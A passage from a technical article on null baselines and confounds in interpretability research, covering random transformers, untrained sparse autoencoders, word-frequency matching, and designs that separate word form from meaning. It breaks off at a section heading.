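*Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper looks for the same kind of false discovery in language models, using three probing tasks and 100 randomised networks for each.

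In the sentiment task, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's average representation of each of 1,000 sentences. The trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from the randomly reinitialised versions of BERT at any layer. At the usual 5% threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks scored as high as the trained one. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers, and a larger set of reviews might have made it detectable.

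Random networks do well, as expected, because words such as "awful" and "wonderful" reveal much of a review's sentiment. The small gain from training is more surprising, since trained embeddings should at least group similar words. Averaging over a whole sentence may partly explain this, because it discards much of what a model could represent about how words combine.

Probes classified the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. The trained model's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers, so the test measures what the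 trained model adds to it. A probe can therefore still tag most words correctly from a layer that fails the test.

The third task used the smallest changes to the model. Ridge regressions (linear regressions that penalise large weights) predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the small language model Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The randomised versions kept the trained embeddings, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained model's late layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

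That distance is better evidence that the gain is reliable than that it is large. The standard deviation here measures how much the 100 random networks differ from one another, so if they differ very little, even a small gain is many standard deviations. The paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight.

The null's drop from 0.45 to 0.38 also complicates the paper's conclusion that the model encodes location beyond what its embeddings hold. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would clearly beat the random layers, but location would be harder to read from it than from the embeddings. A late layer has to beat the embeddings as well to support the conclusion. Beating both would still be a modest result on this dataset, since Garg's classifier reached 0.61 on world places using only the spelling of the names.

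Single words partly predict all three annotations. The paper suggests adding a task where a linear probe cannot read the answer from the tokens. The Othello board would be one candidate.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are also vulnerable, even though they find their features without labels. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained one on a one-layer model with random weights and found many features that responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The researchers could not make sense of other features, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

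Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of five versions: the trained model, one with all weights redrawn at random, one with all weights except the trained embeddings redrawn, the model before its first training step, and a control. The control was a trained model that received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so "knife" had no consistent embedding.

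Heap and colleagues then measured how easily a language model could explain 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in other texts. The score is AUC, where guessing gives 0.50.

On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control, in which words have no fixed vector, stayed close to chance. This shows that the explanations for random networks depend on each word having a fixed vector. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smaller models. Dictionary size might explain this, since each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions. The smallest Pythia's dictionary had about 33,000 features, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in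 its vocabulary. The largest model's had about 262,000, enough to give every token several features.

Several features from the random networks are clear lexical confounds. One responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", yet its automatic description is about people or entities with authority over something. Another responds to "trainers" whether the word refers to tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. A third responds to "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson". If annotators labelled texts about religion, the third feature would match some of their labels even though the network is untrained.

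Heap and colleagues measured this dependence on single tokens with entropy. Let p(t) be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, across the texts that activate it most. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

The entropy of a feature's activation over tokens is zero if the feature responds to one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not increase with depth. In the random models, features that spread over more tokens were also harder to explain. Only the trained model had features that were both spread out and easy to explain, as expected of features for concepts that many words can express.

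A simple calculation helps explain why random layers preserve features. Suppose a representation x is a sparse combination z of directions in a dictionary D, plus some noise ε, so that x = Dz + ε. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed but the sparse pattern z has not, so an SAE can still look for it. Token embeddings are the simplest case, since each position has exactly one token. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network with a nonlinear step could make word vectors easier to encode sparsely, but they left open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create some of it.

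Defenders of SAEs replied to an early version of the paper in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the evaluation and was willing to bet that features from random networks would be much worse. Another pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to explain, because "active on this token" describes them almost perfectly. All three random-network features this commenter had seen in the appendix were single-token features.

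The entropy results support this reply, and Heap and colleagues accept much of it. They claim only that a high average explanation score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models. Earlier work on chess supports the same distinction, since SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a concept in language is often rare in the same way as the word for it, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

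The defence does little to help anyone comparing features with human labels, because a single-token feature is the kind that matches a label through shared words, and a good explanation score will not show that this has happened.

### Randomising part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is on a given token, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

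- a frozen decoder, with directions fixed at random values;
- a nearly frozen decoder, whose directions may move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
- a frozen encoder, in which each feature's activity depends on a fixed random direction, and only the activation threshold and the decoder are learned.

The table shows results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction is the share of the representation's variance that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts concepts such as a person's profession or a text's language from either the most relevant feature or the five most relevant. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing others.

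| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A language model could also explain the nearly frozen decoder's features almost as well as the fully trained ones, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.90.

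Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is much worse at editing, while the nearly frozen decoder comes close on editing but is worse at probing. Across all the models and layers they tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 of single-feature probing and 20 of 30 of editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the nonsignificant comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines equal full training.

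Some of the gaps are nevertheless small enough to be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran standard tests five times on a single SAE from the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random seed of the test. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable, it must be about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores, which is 0.035 for single-feature probing. The frozen decoder's gap of 0.03 is just below this threshold, and the frozen encoder's gap of 0.08 is well above it. The threshold is only a rough guide here because it applies to single runs, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged three.

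The nearly frozen decoder is also not fully random, because training can move its features a long way towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that one of its directions has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given true feature, but it can still line up partially. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with nearly any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 purely random vectors would typically reach only about 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, but lowered the single-feature probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64.

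Probing may be so insensitive to the decoder because it uses only the features' activity, which the encoder computes. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the relevant null for testing whether features match human labels. It did significantly worse than full training at single-feature probing in all eight comparisons on Gemma. But it still scored 0.64, more than 60% of the way from guessing (0.50) to full training (0.72).

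Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the test selects the one that matches best. A random direction can also detect a concept that the trained language model already represents. The frozen encoder therefore tests what the SAE has learned, but not whether the model's representation of the concept goes beyond the words.

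Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs. Chanin's audit found worse problems in two other tests from the same collection, which measure how removing features affects a probe. When these tests removed 500 features at a time, scores fell as the SAE was trained, which would imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

### Human labels and dictionary size

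In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) make an untrained SAE part of their score. They used images in which annotators had marked 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. The SAEs decomposed representations from two trained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

Their method treats each feature as on or off for each image. For every attribute, it finds the feature with the highest F1 against the annotations. F1 combines precision (the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute) with recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature). Since an attribute may be split across several features, a second version combines up to three and counts the attribute as present if any of them is active. The match score is the average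 F1 over all attributes.

Larger dictionaries have an unfair advantage, because they offer more candidates for each attribute. Suppose that a random feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching an attribute well, independently of the others. A dictionary of 128 features then has a 12% chance of containing at least one good match, and a dictionary of 4,096 has a 98% chance. Klotz and colleagues confirmed the effect with untrained SAEs, whose match scores rose steadily over this range for both image collections and both vision models. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

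adjusted score = score of the trained SAE − score of the untrained SAE

After the subtraction, larger SAEs no longer always score higher. For the bird attributes in CLIP, scores for two of the four SAE types peaked at 256 and 512 features and then declined. Scores for objects in everyday scenes mostly kept rising or levelled off.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether existing measures differed between trained and untrained SAEs. One common measure of whether each feature responds to similar images hardly changed when they replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activity. Another, which compares the SAE's features with the original representation, was higher for the untrained SAE. The match scores fell clearly in both cases.

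Edited images separated trained from untrained SAEs most clearly. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one kind of object. They tested whether the features they had matched to an attribute switched on when it was added and off when it was removed. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, although they had matched some annotations by chance. In one type of SAE trained on the bird pictures, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. Some of the extra matches evidently came from things that accompany an attribute rather than from the attribute itself.

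The subtraction would work the same way for texts, but it would not remove the effect of shared words. A larger trained dictionary has room for more features that respond to single words, and each can match an annotation that depends on its word. An untrained SAE may have few such features, so these matches would raise the adjusted score.

The untrained features may also be active on more or fewer texts than the trained ones, which affects how often they match by chance. Many of the SAEs that Klotz and colleagues tested allow exactly 32 active features per image, trained or not, so for a given dictionary size the average feature is active equally often in both. But if training produces many very rare features and a few common ones, while an untrained SAE spreads its activity more evenly, the two still have different chances of matching a rare annotation.

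## Matching controls on word rarity and frequency

A *rarity-matched control* compares the words or features under study with others that are equally rare.

### Why rarity needs its own control

A shared rare word such as "centrifuge" can make two texts look alike to both a model and an annotator, while a shared "the" does not. If 990 of 1,000 texts contain "the" and 5 contain "centrifuge", then 98% of the 499,500 pairs of texts share "the", but only 10 pairs share "centrifuge".

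The usual measure of a word's rarity is its *inverse document frequency*, or idf. For a collection of N texts, of which df contain the word,

idf = ln(N / df)

The idf of "the" is ln(1,000/990), or 0.01, and that of "centrifuge" is ln(1,000/5), or 5.3. TF-IDF multiplies a word's idf by the number of times the word occurs in a text.

A plain count of shared words ignores rarity. Take two pairs of texts in which each text has ten different words and shares four of them with its partner. The first pair shares "the", "of", "and" and "was", each found in 990 texts. The second pair shares "centrifuge" instead of "was". If every other word occurs in 100 texts, the two pairs compare as follows:

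| | Four common words shared | Three common words and "centrifuge" shared |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total idf of the shared words | 0.04 | 5.33 |
| Cosine between TF-IDF vectors | 0.00 | 0.47 |

A partial correlation controlling for the percentage of shared words would treat these two pairs as equal, so the effect of "centrifuge" would remain in the result.

### How to build a matched set

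Matching pairs each annotated item with a similar item that lacks the annotation. The researcher first chooses which properties to match, based on which ones could produce the result by themselves. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), which compares new words with established ones, pairs each new word with a control of similar meaning that is within one percentile of it in frequency rank and within three characters in length.

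Frequency also needs a suitable scale, because a few words are far more common than the rest. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) notes that the most common word and the third most common differ by only two ranks but by 2.3 billion occurrences. A logarithm shrinks such gaps in counts. The Zipf scale, which *MORFES* (2026) uses in a test of Greek word forms, is the base-10 logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words. A word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and a word ten times as common scores 4.

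The researcher then decides how close a match must be. Some researchers sort words into bins and match only within a bin, but two words in the same bin can differ by the bin's full width, and two words with nearly equal frequencies can land in different bins. Others use a *caliper*, a maximum allowed difference between matched words. A caliper of 0.25 on the Zipf scale lets their frequencies differ by a factor of up to 1.8. Some researchers set the caliper in standard deviations, and *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) uses a limit of 0.4 standard deviations.

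Matching usually pairs each annotated item with the closest unused control. The order matters because pairing an item that has many possible controls may use up the only control available for another. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), a study of research grants, avoids this by starting with the applications that have the fewest eligible matches.

After matching, the researcher checks the balance between the two sets. The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) for a property is

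SMD = (mean in the annotated set − mean in the control set) / pooled standard deviation

Many researchers accept an absolute standardized mean difference (SMD) below 0.1. The grant study always divides by the standard deviation from before matching, so the SMD can fall only if the two averages move closer together.

The last step is to report how many items had no match. The grant study kept 1,012 pairs when it required both applications to have the same year, number of reviewers and average review score. Allowing the average scores to differ by up to 0.25 points raised this to 1,773 pairs but left a standardized mean difference of 0.179 in the scores. According to the study, the larger set is also a different sample.

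Setting a minimum share of cases that must remain after matching, before running the analysis, guards against claiming too much from a small subset. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) set this minimum at 80%. In both configurations it tested, the effect was reliably above zero but fewer than 80% of cases remained, so the paper limits its conclusion to the matched subset.

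Matching on more properties loses more items, since fewer pairs agree on all of them. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) matched texts on their SAE features in simulations where the true confounders were known. Matching on a selected subset of the features, rather than all of them, kept more texts and improved the balance for every confounder except religion. For religion, the standardized mean difference still fell from 0.55 before adjustment to about 0.2.

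### Balancing the weapon word

In the invented threat data, 80% of the threats and 20% of the harmless sentences contain a weapon word. The standard deviation is 0.4 in both groups, so the SMD is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To balance the weapon word, the researcher keeps all 100 threats without one and all 100 harmless sentences with one, then randomly draws 100 threats with one and 100 harmless sentences without one. The matched set has 400 sentences and an SMD of zero.

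The rule "weapon word means threat" is now right on 200 of the 400 sentences. The researcher's probe was right on 770 of the 800 sentences that follow the rule, or 96%, so it should be right on about 192.5 of the 200 that remain. It is still right on only 90 of the 200 that break the rule, so its expected score is 282.5/400, or 0.71.

| | All 1,000 sentences | Matched 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-word rule | 0.80 | 0.50 |
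| Researcher's probe | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Alternative probe | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The alternative probe correctly judged 700 of the 800 and 160 of the 200, so its score barely drops after matching. Matching therefore reveals a difference between two probes that had the same overall score.

Discarding 600 sentences barely reduces precision here. Keeping them all and giving each cell equal weight would only lower the standard error of the probe's score from 0.019 to 0.018. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 sentences that break the rule, and the matched set already includes all of them.

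The score of 0.71 describes this probe, which learned from data where weapon words were a useful clue. To find out what the representation contains, the researcher should also balance the training data. Balancing 4,000 training sentences with the same proportions would leave 1,600. A new probe that could detect only weapon words would then score 0.50, and any higher score would have to come from something else in the sentences.

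Even when threats and harmless sentences contain weapon words equally often, those words may differ in rarity. For example, the threats might mostly mention knives and guns, while the harmless sentences, many of them about museums, mention halberds and muskets. A feature that responded to rare words would then still separate the two groups. Researchers can prevent this by also matching the weapon words on the Zipf scale of word frequency.

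### WordNet categories and token frequency

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used matching to test when a model's output weights begin to reflect word meaning. A language model scores every token as a possible next word by multiplying its final vector by a matrix, the readout, which has one row per token. For each of 35 broad categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, they trained a probe to tell the category's rows from all others. They scored each probe by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on tokens inside and outside the category, so guessing gives 0.50.

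In Pythia-160M, the median score rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. Token frequency could explain part of this rise, because the rows of common tokens change differently from those of rare ones. If the animal words in the vocabulary all have middling frequency, a probe could find many of them without any information about animals. A probe that received only a token's frequency, length, spacing and similar properties predicted some categories well early in training.

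He et al. built two nulls. The first replaced the tokens in each category with random tokens from the same bins of frequency, length, spacing (whether the token begins with a space), token type and row norm (the length of the row as a vector). The second shuffled the category labels within those bins, which is a restricted permutation. By training step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both nulls, and all 35 did by step 1,000.

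Each null used only 20 random sets per category, so no p-value could be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. No single category would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 35 tests. The number of categories above the 95th percentile of each null is still convincing, since chance alone would put only about two there.

Matching on row norm may have made the test stricter than necessary. Row norms are learned during training, so if words in a category have similar norms because they have similar meanings, the control removes part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

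Neither null controls for spelling variants. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space, and 37% of the category tokens in the test data had a variant in the training data. A probe could classify these correctly because it was trained on another form of the same word. Random tokens of the same frequency rarely have such variants, so the null scores did not include this advantage.

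When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, stayed at 0.500 throughout training. Its 24 tokens came from 14 words, and its earlier success had depended entirely on the variants. They did not recompute the nulls for the new split, but 34 categories still exceeded the old nulls from step 1,000 onwards. A set matched on frequency, length and spacing can therefore still fail to control for word identity.

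### Matching features on how often they are active

Caliper matching also works for sparse autoencoder features, which differ in rarity too. Zhang and Wang (2026) asked in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* whether the features that contribute most to a representation are harder to explain than the others. They defined a feature's dominance as its average share of the total activation and compared the most dominant quarter of features with the rest. One language model described each feature, and a second used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly they activated the feature. The score is the percentage of rankings that were completely correct.

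Dominant features scored 1.59 points lower, but they were also active much more often, with an SMD of 0.715. Zhang and Wang therefore paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same SAE, requiring the two to be within 5, 10 or 20 percentile points of each other in firing frequency (how often a feature is active):

| Caliper | Dominant features kept | SMD in firing frequency | Difference in score (95% interval) |
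|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| 20 points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| 10 points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 5 points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

Zhang and Wang conclude that firing frequency alone does not explain the difference, because the difference did not shrink as the balance improved. It grew slightly, although the intervals are wide enough for the growth to be noise.

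A narrower caliper improves the balance but loses more features. Only the widest of the three would meet the intervention study's 80% requirement, and it leaves an SMD above 0.1. The unmatched features are probably the ones that are active most often, since dominant features are concentrated at the top of the frequency ranking. The result for the narrowest caliper therefore provides little evidence about features that are active on almost everything.

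These scores come from language models, but the procedure would work equally well for features chosen because they match a human label. It would also improve the untrained-SAE comparison of Klotz and colleagues. A researcher could pair each trained feature with an untrained one that is active on the same number of texts, instead of subtracting the score of a whole untrained dictionary.

Zhang and Wang note that their features, though matched on firing frequency, may still differ in the grammar, position or meaning of what activates them. For example, two features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens are equally rare even if one responds to "centrifuge" and the other to sarcasm.

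### Rarity weighting with a random dictionary

Rarity can also be part of the method under test. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE features to match items across systems, such as the same mathematical problem written in two proof languages. They averaged the feature activations over each item's tokens, multiplied each feature by its inverse document frequency (idf), and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity. The idf is ln(N / (1 + df)), with negative values set to zero, where df is the number of items that activate the feature.

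Since the weighting favours rare features, one might suspect that any sparse set of rare features would do as well. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 features) and nearly the same average number of active features per token, then applied the same weighting. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the correct counterpart comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. These are results for Gemma 2 9B:

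| Task | Words alone | Ordinary representation | Random features with idf | SAE without idf | SAE with idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath (proofs) | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light (proofs) | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| YAGO to Wikidata (categories) | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Chinese to English (conference terms) | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
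| Programs in seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

The random features scored below the ordinary representation on every task, and the learned features scored significantly higher than the random ones in 16 of 17 comparisons. Sparsity and rarity weighting are therefore not enough to explain the learned features' scores. For HOL Light, adding the weighting lowered the random dictionary's score from 0.484 to 0.349. Without learned features, the weighting probably amplified differences unrelated to the mathematics.

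The control matched rarity only on average. The SAE had 127.8 active features per token on the calibration sample and the random encoder had 122.6, but the random encoder's median was 50, and 11% of its features were never active. Idf depends on how often each feature is active, so the two dictionaries had different distributions of weights. A closer control would set a separate threshold for each random feature, so that it was active as often as a particular learned feature. The largest gaps are probably too wide for this mismatch to explain, but the smaller ones might narrow with the closer control.

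Beating random features also doesn't show that a representation beats word matching. The "words alone" column gives the best score from three methods that compare words or runs of letters directly, two of which use TF-IDF. For Metamath, the weighted SAE scores 0.45 higher than the ordinary representation but only 0.05 higher than words alone, closing 12% of the gap between the word score and a perfect score. For HOL Light, it closes 61% of the corresponding gap. On the programs, which use many of the same variable names in every language, words alone score slightly higher than the weighted SAE.

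The weighting shifts the match from common features to rare ones. Features active on more than 1% of ordinary text contributed 56% to 91% of the cosine without the weighting and at most 6% with it. When the method matched "trainstation" in one database to "RailwayStation" in another, two features for railroads and stations contributed 93% of the cosine. Features that responded only to the letters "station" could have produced a similar match.

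Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the features into concepts, notation, particular words and generic features. They gave it only the features' automatically generated descriptions, which can be misleading, as Heap and colleagues found with the "Stark" feature.

### Shared words in Latin literature

Word rarity is not always a nuisance to be controlled for, because annotators may rely on it deliberately. *Loci Similes* (Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 places where a later Latin author draws on an earlier one, such as Jerome's reuse of Virgil's phrase about a voice sticking in the throat. Four specialists judged 275 of these references. They counted shared uncommon words and phrases found in no other Latin text as evidence of borrowing, but their most important criterion was whether the borrowed words brought in meaning from the source.

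For these references, controlling for rarity removes part of what the specialists meant by a borrowing. The control leaves a narrower but still useful question, which is whether the model detects links that are not evident from rare shared words. A researcher could test this by matching each genuine reference with a pair of unrelated passages that share equally rare words. It is better to match on the rarest shared word as well as on total idf, because different sets of shared words can have similar totals. In a collection of 1,000 texts, for example, one word found in 5 texts has about the same total idf as two words found in 71 texts each.

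Schelb and colleagues measured how far success depended on shared words, rather than matching pairs in this way. Their classifier, a fine-tuned XLM-R Large model, took both passages together as input and labelled them as a verbatim reference, an allusion or unrelated. For verbatim references, accuracy rose with word overlap (rank correlation ρ = 0.36 to 0.40). For allusions, the correlation was close to zero and not significant. For unrelated passages, it was about −0.09, so false alarms were slightly more likely when the passages shared more words.

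The classifier did badly on allusions, with an average F1 of 0.11 compared with 0.76 for verbatim references, so the results do not show that it recognises allusions by meaning. The labels also depend on shared words, because a reference counts as verbatim only if it has at least two matching words close together. Verbatim references share 5.11 words on average and allusions only 1.65, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect.

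There is some evidence that the model uses more than shared words. It did better on allusions in Valerius Flaccus than on those in Jerome, although Valerius's allusions share fewer words with their sources. It also did better than classifiers built on word-overlap measures, whose best F1 for allusions was 0.04.

In a search through all 90,546 source passages, BM25, a relative of TF-IDF that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, beat every model that compressed a passage into one vector. It placed 77.6% of the verbatim sources and 29.4% of the allusion sources among its first 100 results, compared with 63.5% and 20.6% for the best of those models.

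### Which texts to count

A word's rarity depends on the collection in which one counts it. A control for shared words that make two annotated texts stand out should count rarity within the annotated texts. Yang and colleagues scored 0.661 on Metamath when they calculated idf from the items they were matching, 0.588 when they used 3,000 other theorems from the same system, and 0.190 when they used general text. General text gave the lowest score because features that are rare in it can be active in almost every formal proof.

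If a model may handle familiar words better than unfamiliar ones, the relevant word counts are those from its training data. Few researchers count words there, because the data are often secret and always large. He and colleagues counted tokens in a separate set of texts, and the vocabulary study used one public web corpus for several models. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026), however, studied the Pythia models, whose training data are public, so it could count how often each word had occurred up to each stage of training. It also used general frequency estimates to represent an average English speaker.

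Agreement between a model and human annotators depends on both how often a word appears in the model's training data and how often the annotators have seen it. Web-page code such as "href" may be very common in the training data but unknown to most annotators, so matching controls on only one of these frequencies would leave the other unbalanced.

General counts are still often a reasonable substitute. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) contains pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences written with common, rare and very rare words, based on general frequency estimates. Language models gave the grammatical sentences steadily lower probabilities as the words became rarer, with rank correlations of 0.979 to 0.993. These correlations describe averages over many sentences, so the estimates could still be far off for a particular word or a specialised subject.

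### Items without a match

Some items have no equally frequent counterpart. The *MORFES* study notes that a language's most irregular verbs, such as "be" and "have", are also among its most common. A researcher matching irregular verbs with regular ones by frequency will run out of regular verbs at the highest frequencies.

When an item has no close match, one solution is to relax the criteria. He et al. did this when a bin was empty. White and Arase took the nearest available frequency when a grammatical pattern had too few suitable verbs, and treated the results for the most affected patterns as descriptive only. Relaxing the match keeps more items but brings back some of the imbalance among the most extreme ones, where the confound is likely to be strongest. Researchers should report how many matches they relaxed and check the balance among those matches separately.

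The other solution is to drop the unmatched items, which changes the mix of threats being tested. Only one threat in five had no weapon word in the original data, compared with half in the matched set, so veiled threats such as "I know where your daughter goes to school" affect the result much more. The probe's 0.71 on the matched set is therefore a fair test of whether it relies on weapon words, but it doesn't reliably predict the probe's accuracy on ordinary messages.

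Selecting cases by their rare words has a similar effect. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, searched Cormac McCarthy's novels for allusions to the King James Bible. One search looked for shared words with an idf above 4, such as "raiment" and "smote", which appear in at most 15 of about 800 reference texts. It could not find "the last and the first suffer equally", which echoes a verse in Mark using only common words. To catch such cases, Cameron added a second search that used a language model to look for biblical rhythm and imagery. A rarity-matched comparison built only from the first search would have left out the allusions that depend least on rare words.

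## Changing the words while the annotation stays the same

Matching can only use the texts a researcher already has, and the invented threat data contain just 100 threats without a weapon word. A researcher can instead write or choose texts so that words and labels vary independently. "I'll be outside your house with a knife" and "I'll be outside your house with my brothers" are both threats, while "I'll bring a knife for the cake" is harmless despite the word "knife". Choo and colleagues followed the same principle when they wrote their misleading queries. New wording usually changes more than the researcher intended, so how to interpret each result depends on what else changed.

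### Crossing word form with meaning

The sentence pairs of Ait Hou and Hwa share a word, a meaning, both or neither. For each of their 407 words, they chose two senses that are far apart in WordNet. They recorded the activity of a layer's neurons at the word's last token and computed the cosine between the two sentences of each pair. Suppose that every pair starts from a similarity of b, that sharing the word adds w, and that sharing the meaning adds m:

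| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | b + w + m | b + w |
| Different word | b + m | b |

Their *lexical contribution ratio* divides the excess of word-only over meaning-only similarity by the full range, from sharing neither to sharing both. With the entries above, this becomes

R = (w − m) / (w + m)

The word's share of the combined effect, w/(w + m), is then (1 + R)/2. As GPT-2's ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%. Even in the last layer, sharing a word adds nearly twice as much similarity as sharing a meaning.

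The ratio does not fall steadily in every model. In ELECTRA, a model of the same size as BERT, it drops from 0.69 to 0.25 by the middle layers and then rises to 0.54. The ratio also depends on which words are used. When Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the analysis with 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57. They describe this as a close match to the first result, but the word's share in the last layer was 79%, compared with 65% in the first analysis.

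### Whether the two effects add up

The table assumes that sharing a meaning adds the same amount whether or not the pair also shares a word. The interaction measures any departure from this:

I = (both shared) − (word only) − (meaning only) + (neither)

Ait Hou and Hwa found that *I* stayed between −0.04 and 0.04 in all models and treat it as small, but 0.04 would be large for Llama 2 70B. Averaged over that model's layers, similarity is 0.117 for pairs that share only the word and 0.076 for pairs that share only the meaning. These averages and the ratio of 0.45 give a full range of about 0.09. Sharing a meaning would therefore add less than 0.01 to the similarity of two different words if *I* were 0.04, and more than 0.04 if *I* were −0.04.

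Word-only similarity minus meaning-only similarity equals w − m whatever the interaction is. The main finding, that a shared form outweighs a shared meaning in all nine models, therefore holds without additivity, and only the exact shares depend on it.

Additivity clearly fails for the input embeddings. Sharing a meaning tends to make the embeddings of different words more similar, as with synonyms, but it adds nothing when the word is the same, because "bank" has the same embedding in both senses. The ratios of 0.71 to 0.88 for raw embeddings therefore don't convert into shares in the same way.

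Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which probably makes m too low and the ratio too high. Ait Hou and Hwa also found usable synonyms for only 251 of the 407 words. To check that these words were typical, they measured how much more similar same-word pairs are when their meanings match than when they differ, and found no significant gap between words with and without synonyms. But in their additive model this difference equals m, so the check covers only the effect of meaning, not that of the word. A version of the ratio that needs no synonyms is more reassuring. It divides (word only − neither) by (both − neither), which gives the word's share directly, and it follows a similar course through the layers for all 407 words.

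### Neurons and features that ignore the sense

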